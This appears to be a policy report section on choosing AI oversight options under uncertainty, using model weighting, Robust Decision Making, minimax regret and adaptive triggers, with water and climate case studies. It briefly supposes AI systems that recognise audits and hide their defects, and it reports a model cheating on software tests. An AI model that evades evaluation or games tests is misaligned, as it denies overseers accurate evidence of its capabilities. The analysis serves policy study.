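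The models' projections of how many people would be infected varied widely, but their rankings of the options were largely the same. In the combined results, up to half the population could be infected if all workplaces reopened, and restrictions cut median infections by 82 per cent. No intermediate policy in the models did well on both health and the length of closures, so officials still had to decide how much closure they would accept.

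An AI authority could copy this design by giving several teams the same description of three options and asking each team to rank them: (A) voluntary commitments, (B) yearly audits, and (C) audits before each major training run or release, with a power to halt. It should expect less agreement. In almost any epidemic model, fewer contacts lead to fewer infections, which guaranteed part of the agreement on closing workplaces. Nobody has established a comparable relation between audits and harm from AI.

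### Climate models that run too hot

Climate researchers long weighted models equally when averaging their projections. This became hard to defend when some of the newest models produced more warming than other evidence supported. In *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) urged researchers to stop simply averaging all the models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already used other evidence, including observed warming, to adjust the projections in its 2021 report.

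Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) used a formula that considers both accuracy and duplication, in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Dᵢ measures how far model i is from past observations, and Sᵢⱼ measures how far it is from model j. The two σ values set how strongly each distance counts. The distance between two identical models is zero, so the denominator doubles and each gets half the weight it would have had alone. In a high-emissions scenario, weighting 33 models this way lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C, relative to 1995–2014.

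The case against such weighting is that a model can match the past for the wrong reasons, and a hot model may represent a process that the others miss. Down-weighting it could hide the projection that matters most to an official planning for the worst case. Reporting the results with and without the weights would avoid this.

### Weights when there are few outcomes to score

Brunner and colleagues could score climate models against about 35 years of temperature and pressure data, and the COVID-19 hubs could score their teams every week. There is much less data for scoring AI forecasters. If one forecaster is right 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the worse one has a 41 per cent chance of doing at least as well as the better one on ten independent yes-or-no questions. With 500 questions, that chance falls below one in a thousand. Few AI forecasters have answered that many comparable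 questions, and most answers depend on the same few events.

Analysts can correct for duplication now, because the correction compares models with each other and doesn't require outcomes. Suppose four forecasts based on METR's data all give 300 days, and one based on other evidence gives 700. Weighting all five equally gives an average of 380 days. If the four METR-based forecasts together get the same weight as the fifth, the average is 500 days.

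With so few outcomes, officials could sensibly group models by the evidence they use, start with equal weights for each group, and lower a group's weight only for a specific reason. If changing a group's weight changes the preferred option, officials should see both results.

### What forecasters' records show

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress with many predictions tied to specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

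The grade depends partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66 per cent, while individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They preferred the category figures. They were grading their own work, but they published the method and the result was unfavourable to their scenario.

Other forecasters expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and skilled generalist forecasters had given it 2.3 per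 cent.

Forecasts can quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6 appeared, she expected more than 100 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also doubted that METR could make tasks long enough to measure the horizon, and nobody can use a forecast to set weights if its outcome cannot be measured.

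These records give no simple correction for future forecasts. An official might double the timelines in AI 2027 because it predicted faster progress than occurred, but Cotra's record suggests shortening timelines.

The AI Futures Project has revised its models in public. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. The forecasters now considered the time horizon a weak basis for the forecast, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon would amount to automated coding.

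### One report that moved many forecasts

In November 2026 many forecasts changed at once in response to a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI systems at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

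Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expected an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50 per cent. He also asked why forecasters had needed METR's report to believe what the companies were already saying about their pace.

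Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters could not check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report left out too much. If ten forecasters move their dates forward because of one report, an official should count the ten changes as one new piece of evidence and record METR's range of 1.3 to 3 with it.

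The estimate also covers tasks whose results a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that this progress might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has since tried to measure such work. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

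Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He relies mainly on data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

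Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a rough comparison:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | About 50 minutes | Just over 2 hours |
| 80 per cent horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These values are very uncertain because there are only two points for each month, and the 80 per cent horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, they suggest why both sides can find support in the same company's results. The 50 per cent horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend since 2023, although it is far shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for the best systems on its own tasks. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grows, which fits Naam's finding that it rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast. An official deciding how closely people must supervise AI research would need the 80 per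 cent figure, or a stricter one, and should ask OpenAI for results on shorter tasks before relying on it.

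## Choosing an option that holds up if the model is wrong

Officials often have to choose while forecasts still conflict. They can look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many futures and models, even if it is not the best in any of them. Robust Decision Making, introduced earlier, is a procedure for finding one.

### The four steps of Robust Decision Making

Lempert and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps and illustrate it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California.

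First, the people involved agree on their goals, the main uncertainties and at least one option to test. The agency began with its 25-year plan from 2005, which would raise groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent but did not account for climate change. The plan would count as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate.

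Second, analysts test each option against many possible futures. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

Third, they look for what the failures have in common. Three of six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: a fall of at least 10 per cent in rain and snow, a fall of at least 3 per cent in the amount that seeps into the aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water.

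Fourth, they revise the options and compare the trade-offs. RAND tried a version of the plan in which the agency would check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and invest more if the gap passed a threshold. This version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose to add some early investment in recycling and storage, which cut the failures to 25. Adopting every proposed measure would have prevented almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

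The exercise assigned no probabilities to the 200 futures, so the fall from 120 failures to 25 does not mean that the risk fell from 60 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Lempert and colleagues report that the exercise helped to build agreement, even among people who doubted climate change, though this is the developers' own account.

### Finding the conditions in which an option fails

An analyst might spot the failing combination of six uncertain factors on a chart, but with dozens of factors and thousands of runs, the analyst needs scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few conditions that best separate an option's failures from its successes. Those conditions become a scenario specific to the option under test, whereas GO-Science's experts chose their five AI scenarios before testing any particular policy.

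The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain factor, and starts with a box around all the points. The algorithm tries cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, typically containing about 5 per cent of the points, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures inside. It then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because each cut removes so few points that one poor cut has little effect on the result. At the end, the algorithm puts slices back if that raises the share of failures. The analyst can inspect every box produced along the way and choose one.

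*Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) gives three measures of a good box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail, and coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. Interpretability means the box has few enough conditions for people to understand.

Suppose an analyst runs yearly audits (option B) through 1,000 invented futures and counts any cost above £20 billion as a failure. Two factors vary evenly: the doubling time of AI systems' time horizons, from 3 to 8 months, and the share of tests that AI systems recognise, from 0 to 100 per cent. Audits fail in 200 runs, and PRIM might produce these boxes:

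| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Doubling time under 5 months, and over 40% of tests recognised | 240 | 180 | 75% | 90% |
| Doubling time under 4.5 months, and over 50% of tests recognised | 150 | 135 | 90% | 68% |

An official who wants an early warning would probably use the middle box, which misses only 20 failures. Someone who has to justify an expensive emergency measure might prefer the last box, where only 15 of the 150 runs are false alarms.

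A box's sides run parallel to the axes, so it describes some failures badly. If rapid progress can make up for a low rate of test recognition, and a high rate can make up for slow progress, the failures lie beyond a diagonal line. Any box will then include many successes or leave out many failures. Analysts can rotate the axes to fit the line, but each condition then combines several factors and is harder to explain to a minister.

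Lempert's example is the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan, which set 2035 goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gas emissions. Scenario discovery showed that the plan's success depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of vehicles and on how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth. Regional planners can monitor these factors but largely can't control them. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, an online guide, lists other examples from climate adaptation, emissions policy and water management.

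### Four rules for choosing

Even when officials know when each option fails, they need a rule for choosing one. The table below gives invented costs, in billions of pounds, for the three options from earlier: A (voluntary commitments), B (yearly audits) and C (audits before each major training run or release, with a power to halt). The costs include the burden of oversight and the harm from AI. Regret is how much more an option costs in a given future than the cheapest option for that future.

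| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Highest cost | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 60 | 60 | 44 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| C | 18 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 16 |

If Cᵢ(x) is the cost of option x in future i, and pᵢ is the probability of that future, four common rules are:

- Expected value: choose the option with the lowest average cost, Σ pᵢCᵢ(x).
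- Worst case: choose the option whose highest cost is lowest.
- Minimax regret: calculate the regret Rᵢ(x) = Cᵢ(x) − min Cᵢ, where min Cᵢ is the lowest cost of any option in that future, and choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.
- Satisficing: set an acceptable cost and choose the option that meets it in the most futures.

Suppose officials put the probabilities of slow, steady and fast progress at 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The expected cost of A is then (0.80 × 2) + (0.15 × 12) + (0.05 × 60), or 6.4. This is the lowest of the three, since B has an expected cost of 6.55 and C of 17. If the probabilities are 78, 16 and 6 per cent instead, A costs 7.08 and B costs 6.82, so B is the best choice. The best option therefore changes when the probabilities shift by one or two percentage points, and no forecaster's record is good enough to tell 80 per cent from 78.

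B is the best option under minimax regret because its greatest regret is 14, compared with 44 for A and 16 for C. A's regret is greatest in fast progress, where A costs 60 and C costs 16. C's regret is greatest in slow progress, where C costs 18 and A costs 2. Under the worst-case rule, C is best because it never costs more than 18. C is also the only option that costs 20 or less in every future, so satisficing with that limit gives the same result.

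Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that the worst-case rule's choice can depend entirely on a future that oversight hardly affects. Suppose a fourth future contains a catastrophe, with a loss of 101 under A, 100 under B and 102 under C. The rule would switch from C to B because B's loss in that future is 1 or 2 lower, whatever happens in the others. Minimax regret would still pick B for the original reason, since no option's regret in the catastrophe exceeds 2. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy modelling, describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

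Anderson and Zachary compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, drawing every cost from between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the lowest expected cost, the best possible rule in that test, would give 0.325. Minimax regret came close to that result, but none of the problems contained a rare and enormous cost.

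### Designing a better option

B does badly when progress is fast, and C does badly when it is slow, so option D combines them. It starts as B and switches to C if a trigger is met. The trigger is an observable value or event, fixed in advance, that indicates fast progress. Suppose D costs 6, 8 and 20 in the three futures. It costs slightly more than B in the first two because the government has to monitor progress and keep C ready. In the third, it costs 4 more than C because some harm occurs before the switch.

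D is never the cheapest option, but its greatest regret is only 4. It also meets the limit of 20 in every future, provided the trigger works (the next section explains how it can fail). C is still the better choice under the worst-case rule, because its highest cost is 18, compared with 20 for D. With probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, D has an expected cost of 7.0, compared with 6.4 for A. Officials can treat the difference of £600 million as an insurance premium that reduces the cost of fast progress from £60 billion to £20 billion.

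All these costs come from a model, which may have the wrong form. An analyst can add columns for a second model, just as for another future. Suppose that in the second model the most capable AI systems recognise audits and hide their defects. The costs of slow and steady progress stay the same, but fast progress costs 60 under A, 50 under B, 35 under C and 38 under D. Across both models, D's greatest regret is still 4, while B's rises to 15. But no option meets the limit of 20 in the new column, so officials would have to find another option or accept a higher cost.

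### A full application: the Colorado River

The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010, seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a study of whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. The Bureau had RAND try out Robust Decision Making on the problem before using it in the main study, which appeared in 2012.

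The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. The flows came from historical records, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models. The analysts ran each future through the Bureau's planning model, which simulates 12 reservoirs month by month.

They focused on two goals. The upper states had to pass on an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year over each ten-year period (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

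Scenario discovery showed that present management put Lake Mead at risk if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Both conditions were in the historical record, so the lower states were vulnerable even without climate change. The upper states' goal was at risk from low flows that appeared only in projections of future climate.

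The states and other interested parties then put together four portfolios of measures such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. Each year in the simulations, managers checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, they adopted the next measure in the portfolio, starting with those that gave the most water for their cost.

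In futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the broadest portfolio and one designed for reliability. They cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio designed to protect the environment cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion, but the lake was critically low more often. A fourth portfolio included only measures found in both the reliability and environmental portfolios, which kept costs down but gave less protection. The analysis showed the tradeoffs between the portfolios but did not rank them, so the states still had to decide how much reliability to pay for.

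In follow-up work, RAND researcher Evan Bloom compared these adaptive plans with two fixed ones. He defined regret as the extra water needed each year to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Continuing present management had high regret in dry futures, and adopting every measure at once had high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, but they still led to too little investment in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Option D has the same weakness, because the government learns which future it is in only after some of the harm or expense has occurred.

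The states and the Bureau then developed the measures with the least regret. For the river's rules after 2026, the Bureau is assembling 400 flow sequences from four methods, according to Maven's Notebook (2025), a California water news site. The Bureau aims to identify conditions that lead to bad results rather than to predict the flow.

The Bureau started with a working model of the river and a long record of its flow. An AI authority has no equivalent of either. It could follow the same steps, but its first counts of failures would mostly reflect invented relationships in its model. It should use those counts mainly to decide which relationships to study.

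### Ranges, lists and unlikely futures

The analyst's choice of ranges can change how often an option appears to fail. In the earlier example, B failed in 200 of 1,000 futures when the doubling time varied from 3 to 8 months. If the analyst extended the range to 13 months and B never failed when the doubling time was above 8 months, its failure rate would drop from 20 to 10 per cent without any new evidence about AI. This happens because sampling evenly from a range treats every part of it as equally likely, even if the analyst never states that assumption.

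In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the analyst starts from a best estimate and widens the range around it until each option breaks a set limit, rather than fixing the range in advance. The analyst then prefers the option that stays within the limit over the widest range. If steady progress is the best estimate, the limit is £20 billion, and costs change evenly between steady and fast progress, A breaks the limit one-sixth of the way to fast progress and B just over halfway, while C and D stay within it all the way.

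Critics of info-gap theory, notably the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that the method tests an option only near the best estimate, which may be badly wrong when uncertainty is deep. The objection is strong for a law meant to last ten years. The method is better suited to decisions with shorter horizons, where the best estimate is rough but usable.

Minimax regret can also depend on very few futures. Anderson and Zachary prove that, if officials are choosing a single number, such as a yearly audit budget, at most two futures determine the answer, however many the analyst runs. The proof assumes that costs fall and then rise as the budget grows. They conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In the original table, the choice between B and C depends on B's cost in fast progress and C's in slow progress.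 If B's cost were 33 instead of 30, the minimax regret choice would be C.

The result of minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. If A were removed from the table, B would be the cheapest option in slow progress, at 5, and C's greatest regret would fall from 16 to 13. B's would still be 14, so the rule would select C instead of B, even though A is not selected in either case. UK appraisal rules keep business as usual on every shortlist, which in this example would keep A in the table and so favour B.

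Anderson and Zachary warn that this effect lets people manipulate a decision by adding an option they do not expect to win. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best may help prevent this. They show that this measure is less sensitive to extreme costs, although removing A would still change the choice from B to C here. D is a better choice because it has the smallest regret with or without A.

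Another problem is that separate teams applying the rule can make different choices than a single team would. Suppose each of two safeguards causes a loss of 3 if progress is slow and prevents a loss of 4 if it is fast. A team considering one safeguard would adopt it, because the greatest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it, so two teams considering one each would adopt both. A single team considering both would adopt only one, because the greatest regret is 8 with neither, 4 with one and 6 with both.

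A future that few experts believe in can also dominate the result. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 climate-economy models from published components. They found the best emissions path under each model, then tested every path in every model. The path chosen by minimax regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A path that maximises average welfare, with equal weight on each model, does so nearly 30 years later.

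The highest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. In a given model, emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best total caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less.

Rennels and colleagues also chose the path with the lowest mean regret, which gives less weight to extreme cases, and emissions again reached zero in 2050. They conclude that the result is not very sensitive to the form of regret. But with equal weights and the same scale, minimising mean regret must pick the same path from a given list as maximising mean welfare, because in each future regret measures every option against the same best result. Some of the 30-year gap must therefore come from the list of paths or the way they measured regret, rather than from greater caution.

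### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should update with evidence, object to leaving probabilities out. Minimax regret gives the same answer whether fast progress has a 30 per cent chance or a one-in-a-million chance. The only way an analyst can use evidence against a future is to delete that future from the table, which is crude.

They also have a formal argument. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for each future and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is to them. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for rules based on regret. If there are at least three options, and the ranking of any two doesn't depend on the others, the rule amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.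 They also give an example in which no set of probabilities would justify choosing the minimax regret option.

Other theorists have instead derived minimax regret from conditions that let the list of options have a limited effect on how they are ranked. The proofs therefore show what officials give up with each rule, but not which conditions they should accept.

Some objections to expected value apply only to the simple version used so far, which treats a loss of £60 billion as twice as bad as one of £30 billion. Officials could give large losses extra weight, for example by squaring every cost. With probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the scores are then 58 for D, 72 for B, 205 for A and 294 for C, where lower is better. So a cautious Bayesian can choose D without using regret.

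Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise for officials who know something about the probabilities but not enough to state them. Suppose they agree only that slow progress is at least as likely as steady progress, and steady at least as likely as fast. The analyst then finds the highest expected cost each option could have under any probabilities that fit this ranking:

| Option | Highest expected cost |
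|---|---|
| A | 24.7 |
| B | 14 |
| C | 18 |
| D | 11.3 |

Without D, the worst-case rule picked C, but this version would pick B. It uses the officials' limited knowledge without requiring them to choose between 80 and 78 per cent.

### Adding probabilities last

Supporters of Robust Decision Making reply that they can add probabilities at the end of the analysis, and that officials then need to debate a probability only if it would change their choice.

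*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates the approach with a comparison of carbon taxes alone and carbon taxes combined with subsidies for clean technology. The analysts tested both policies in 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They then plotted which policy did better as two probabilities varied, the chance of severe climate damage and the chance that problems such as poor information would slow the spread of new technology. Taxes alone did better only when both probabilities were low. The analysts had based this conclusion on a few of the inputs, so they had a computer search the others for plausible futures that would overturn it, and it found none.

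In the AI example, D has a lower expected cost than A or B if the chance of fast progress is above one in eleven (about 9 per cent), and a lower expected cost than C if that chance is below 50 per cent. Officials do not need to decide how to divide the remaining probability between slow and steady progress, because the split does not affect either result.

The earlier forecasts of a major acceleration in AI, with medians of 20 per cent from specialists and 8 per cent from generalists, fall on either side of the 9 per cent threshold. If officials treat that acceleration as fast progress, B would cost on average £1.2 billion more than D using the specialists' figure, but only £120 million less using the generalists' figure. D is therefore the safer of the two for an official who cannot tell which group to believe.

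That conclusion depends more on the trigger than on the forecasts. If a late switch raised D's cost under fast progress from 20 to 28, D would beat B only when the chance of fast progress was above one in three, which is higher than either group's median forecast.

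## Setting triggers for changing course

Planners call option D an adaptive plan. It starts with yearly audits (option B) and switches to the stricter option C if progress turns out to be fast. Such a plan has four parts: a first policy, indicators to watch, triggers that set off a change, and next steps prepared in advance. An official can adopt one without yet knowing how fast AI will progress, but needs to find out early enough to act.

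### Drawing the plan as pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to design such plans for water management. Planners first define success, then estimate across many scenarios how long each action would continue to meet that standard. An action reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the standard. Planners need only a rough date for this, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

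Planners then join the actions into sequences, called pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. They choose a few preferred pathways, decide what to monitor, set the triggers, and write down which steps to take now and which can wait.

The result looks like a metro map. Each action is a coloured line that runs left to right through time and ends at its tipping point, and stations mark where planners can switch to another action. In one hypothetical example, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every climate scenario. Action B would work for only about five more years, and action C would eventually fail in only one scenario. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route.

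Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They estimated that existing water policy would meet its objectives for about 30 years, and that improvements to it would add about ten more. They call this a tentative test with many simplifying assumptions. They accept that following one plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works, because nobody can observe how a different plan would have performed.

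On a map for AI oversight, option B's line would end where yearly audits no longer keep harm to an acceptable level. Option D would follow that line and then switch to C. In the earlier scenario discovery example, audits usually failed if time horizons doubled in under 5 months and AI systems recognised over 40 per cent of tests, which suggests monitoring both. Those limits were invented, but an analyst could use the limits from a real model as triggers. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months, already under the example's limit, so the switch would depend on how often AI systems recognise tests. That is hard to measure, because a system may recognise a test without showing it.

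A plan can also include a trigger for relaxing the rules. For instance, if progress stalled for two years, the government could return from C to B. Without such a trigger, one false alarm could leave the stricter rules in place indefinitely.

### Allowing for lead time

Lead time is the time between noticing a change and having the next policy in force. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) subtract the lead time from the date of a tipping point to find what they call a decision node, the last moment a government can decide and still be ready.

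For AI, the lead time also determines how low the trigger must be. If time horizons double every T months and the lead time is L months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the new policy applies. Suppose a law takes 18 months. If horizons double every 4 months, they grow about 23-fold in that time, and if they double every 7 months, about 6-fold. The trigger has to sit that far below the level officials fear. The table shows where it would be if they feared a horizon of 160 hours:

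| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 4 months | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 months | 113 hours | 131 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A government that expected this horizon to double every four months would have expected it to reach 160 hours about 15 months later. If the government considered 160 hours dangerous and still had to pass a law, it was already late in February 2026.

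A shorter lead time also makes it less important to know which forecast is right. With 18 months, the two triggers in the table differ almost fourfold, but with two months they differ by only 16 per cent. The government can shorten the lead time by doing the slow work in advance. For option D, it could pass C's powers into law now, leave them unused until a minister activates them, and keep trained auditors in reserve. The extra £1 billion that D costs if progress is slow or steady already covers this.

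Officials also have to add the time it takes to measure progress. METR says evaluating one AI system usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it does not evaluate every important release. At one point in 2026, it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Such an indicator can miss systems that companies use only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three systems that it had not released by early November. A trigger based on public systems would have missed them, so option D would need to require companies to report internal results.

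### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fire when the change is not needed, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire in time when it is, which is a miss. Option D's cost of £20 billion in fast progress assumed that the trigger worked. A miss would cost £31 billion, because the country would suffer B's £30 billion and would have spent £1 billion on monitoring and preparation for nothing. If q is the probability that the trigger fires in time, the expected cost of D in fast progress, in billions of pounds, is

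20q + 31(1 − q) = 31 − 11q

With a trigger that works half the time, this is £25.5 billion, still less than B's £30 billion. But D costs £1 billion more than B if progress is slow or steady, so the comparison also depends on p, the chance of fast progress. If there are no false alarms, D is cheaper than B on average when p × q is greater than 1/11. With the specialist forecasters' median of 20 per cent, the trigger has to work at least 46 per cent of the time. With the generalists' 8 per cent, even a perfect trigger would not make D cheaper on average.

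A missed trigger matters more under minimax regret. If officials count "fast progress with a missed trigger" as a separate future, D's greatest regret rises from 4 to 15. B's is 14, so the rule now selects B, however unlikely the miss is. Officials who prefer D therefore have to make some judgment about q.

Lowering the trigger reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose that, when officials check, the true time horizon is 8 hours in slow progress and 32 hours in fast progress. Suppose also that the measured value has a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3.5 of the true one, roughly the width of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. A false alarm in slow progress brings in C unnecessarily and costs £19 billion instead of £6 billion. If slow progress has an 80 per cent chance and fast progress 20 per cent, the results are:

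| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm in slow progress | Chance of a miss in fast progress | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 31% | 5% | £3.3bn |
| 16 hours | 14% | 14% | £1.8bn |
| 23 hours | 5% | 30% | £1.2bn |

The highest of these triggers is the cheapest because slow progress is four times as likely as fast. But a perfect trigger would make D only £1.2 billion cheaper than B on average, so the errors cancel nearly all of that saving. If the measurement were accurate to within a factor of two, as METR says it often is, a trigger at 18 hours would lose only about £230 million. Better tests would then be worth nearly £1 billion to this government.

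The example assumes that officials act on a single measurement and never correct a mistake. They could wait for a second result, but waiting adds to the lead time.

They could also use different triggers for different steps. The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and drought, has ten experts looking for signs that its plan needs to change. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that such a group could call a trend a strong signal if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, and a weak signal at up to 25 per cent. A weak signal justifies research or preparation, but building an expensive flood defence usually requires a strong one. When the experts warned that sea level might rise faster than expected, the programme commissioned more research and did not change its building plans.

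Under option D, a weak signal could prompt the ministry to recruit auditors, and a strong one could prompt it to adopt C. Recruiting auditors at the weak signal shortens the lead time if the strong one comes. If the auditors turn out not to be needed, recruiting them still costs much less than adopting C unnecessarily.

### How indicators fail

Haasnoot and colleagues ask whether an indicator is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can act on it. One indicator rarely meets all five criteria. Flood damage convinces people, but severe floods are too rare to show a trend quickly. A river's average summer flow shows change earlier but is less persuasive as a reason to build a dam. Serious AI incidents are likewise convincing but too rare to show a trend quickly, while time horizons show change earlier but are less persuasive as a reason to act.

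In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026), only five of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a system fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to say how much more it could do.

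This limit conflicts with the advice to shorten the lead time. A government with a two-month lead time could wait until horizons passed 113 hours, but the tests could not have reliably detected when that happened. A trigger at 7 hours was measurable, but AI systems had already passed it.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. This second-hand account suggests that the new tasks reach well beyond 16 hours. An authority that uses a time horizon as a trigger should pay for harder tasks before AI systems reach the limit of the existing ones, and name a second indicator to use if the systems reach that limit before the harder tasks are ready.

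Whether a trigger fires can also depend on the scoring rules. A 16-hour trigger would have fired for GPT-5.6 Sol if METR had counted cheating as success, but not if it had counted cheating as failure. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do in real research, a trigger based on benchmarks could produce false alarms. Requiring some evidence from real work would reduce false alarms, but that evidence usually arrives later than benchmark results.

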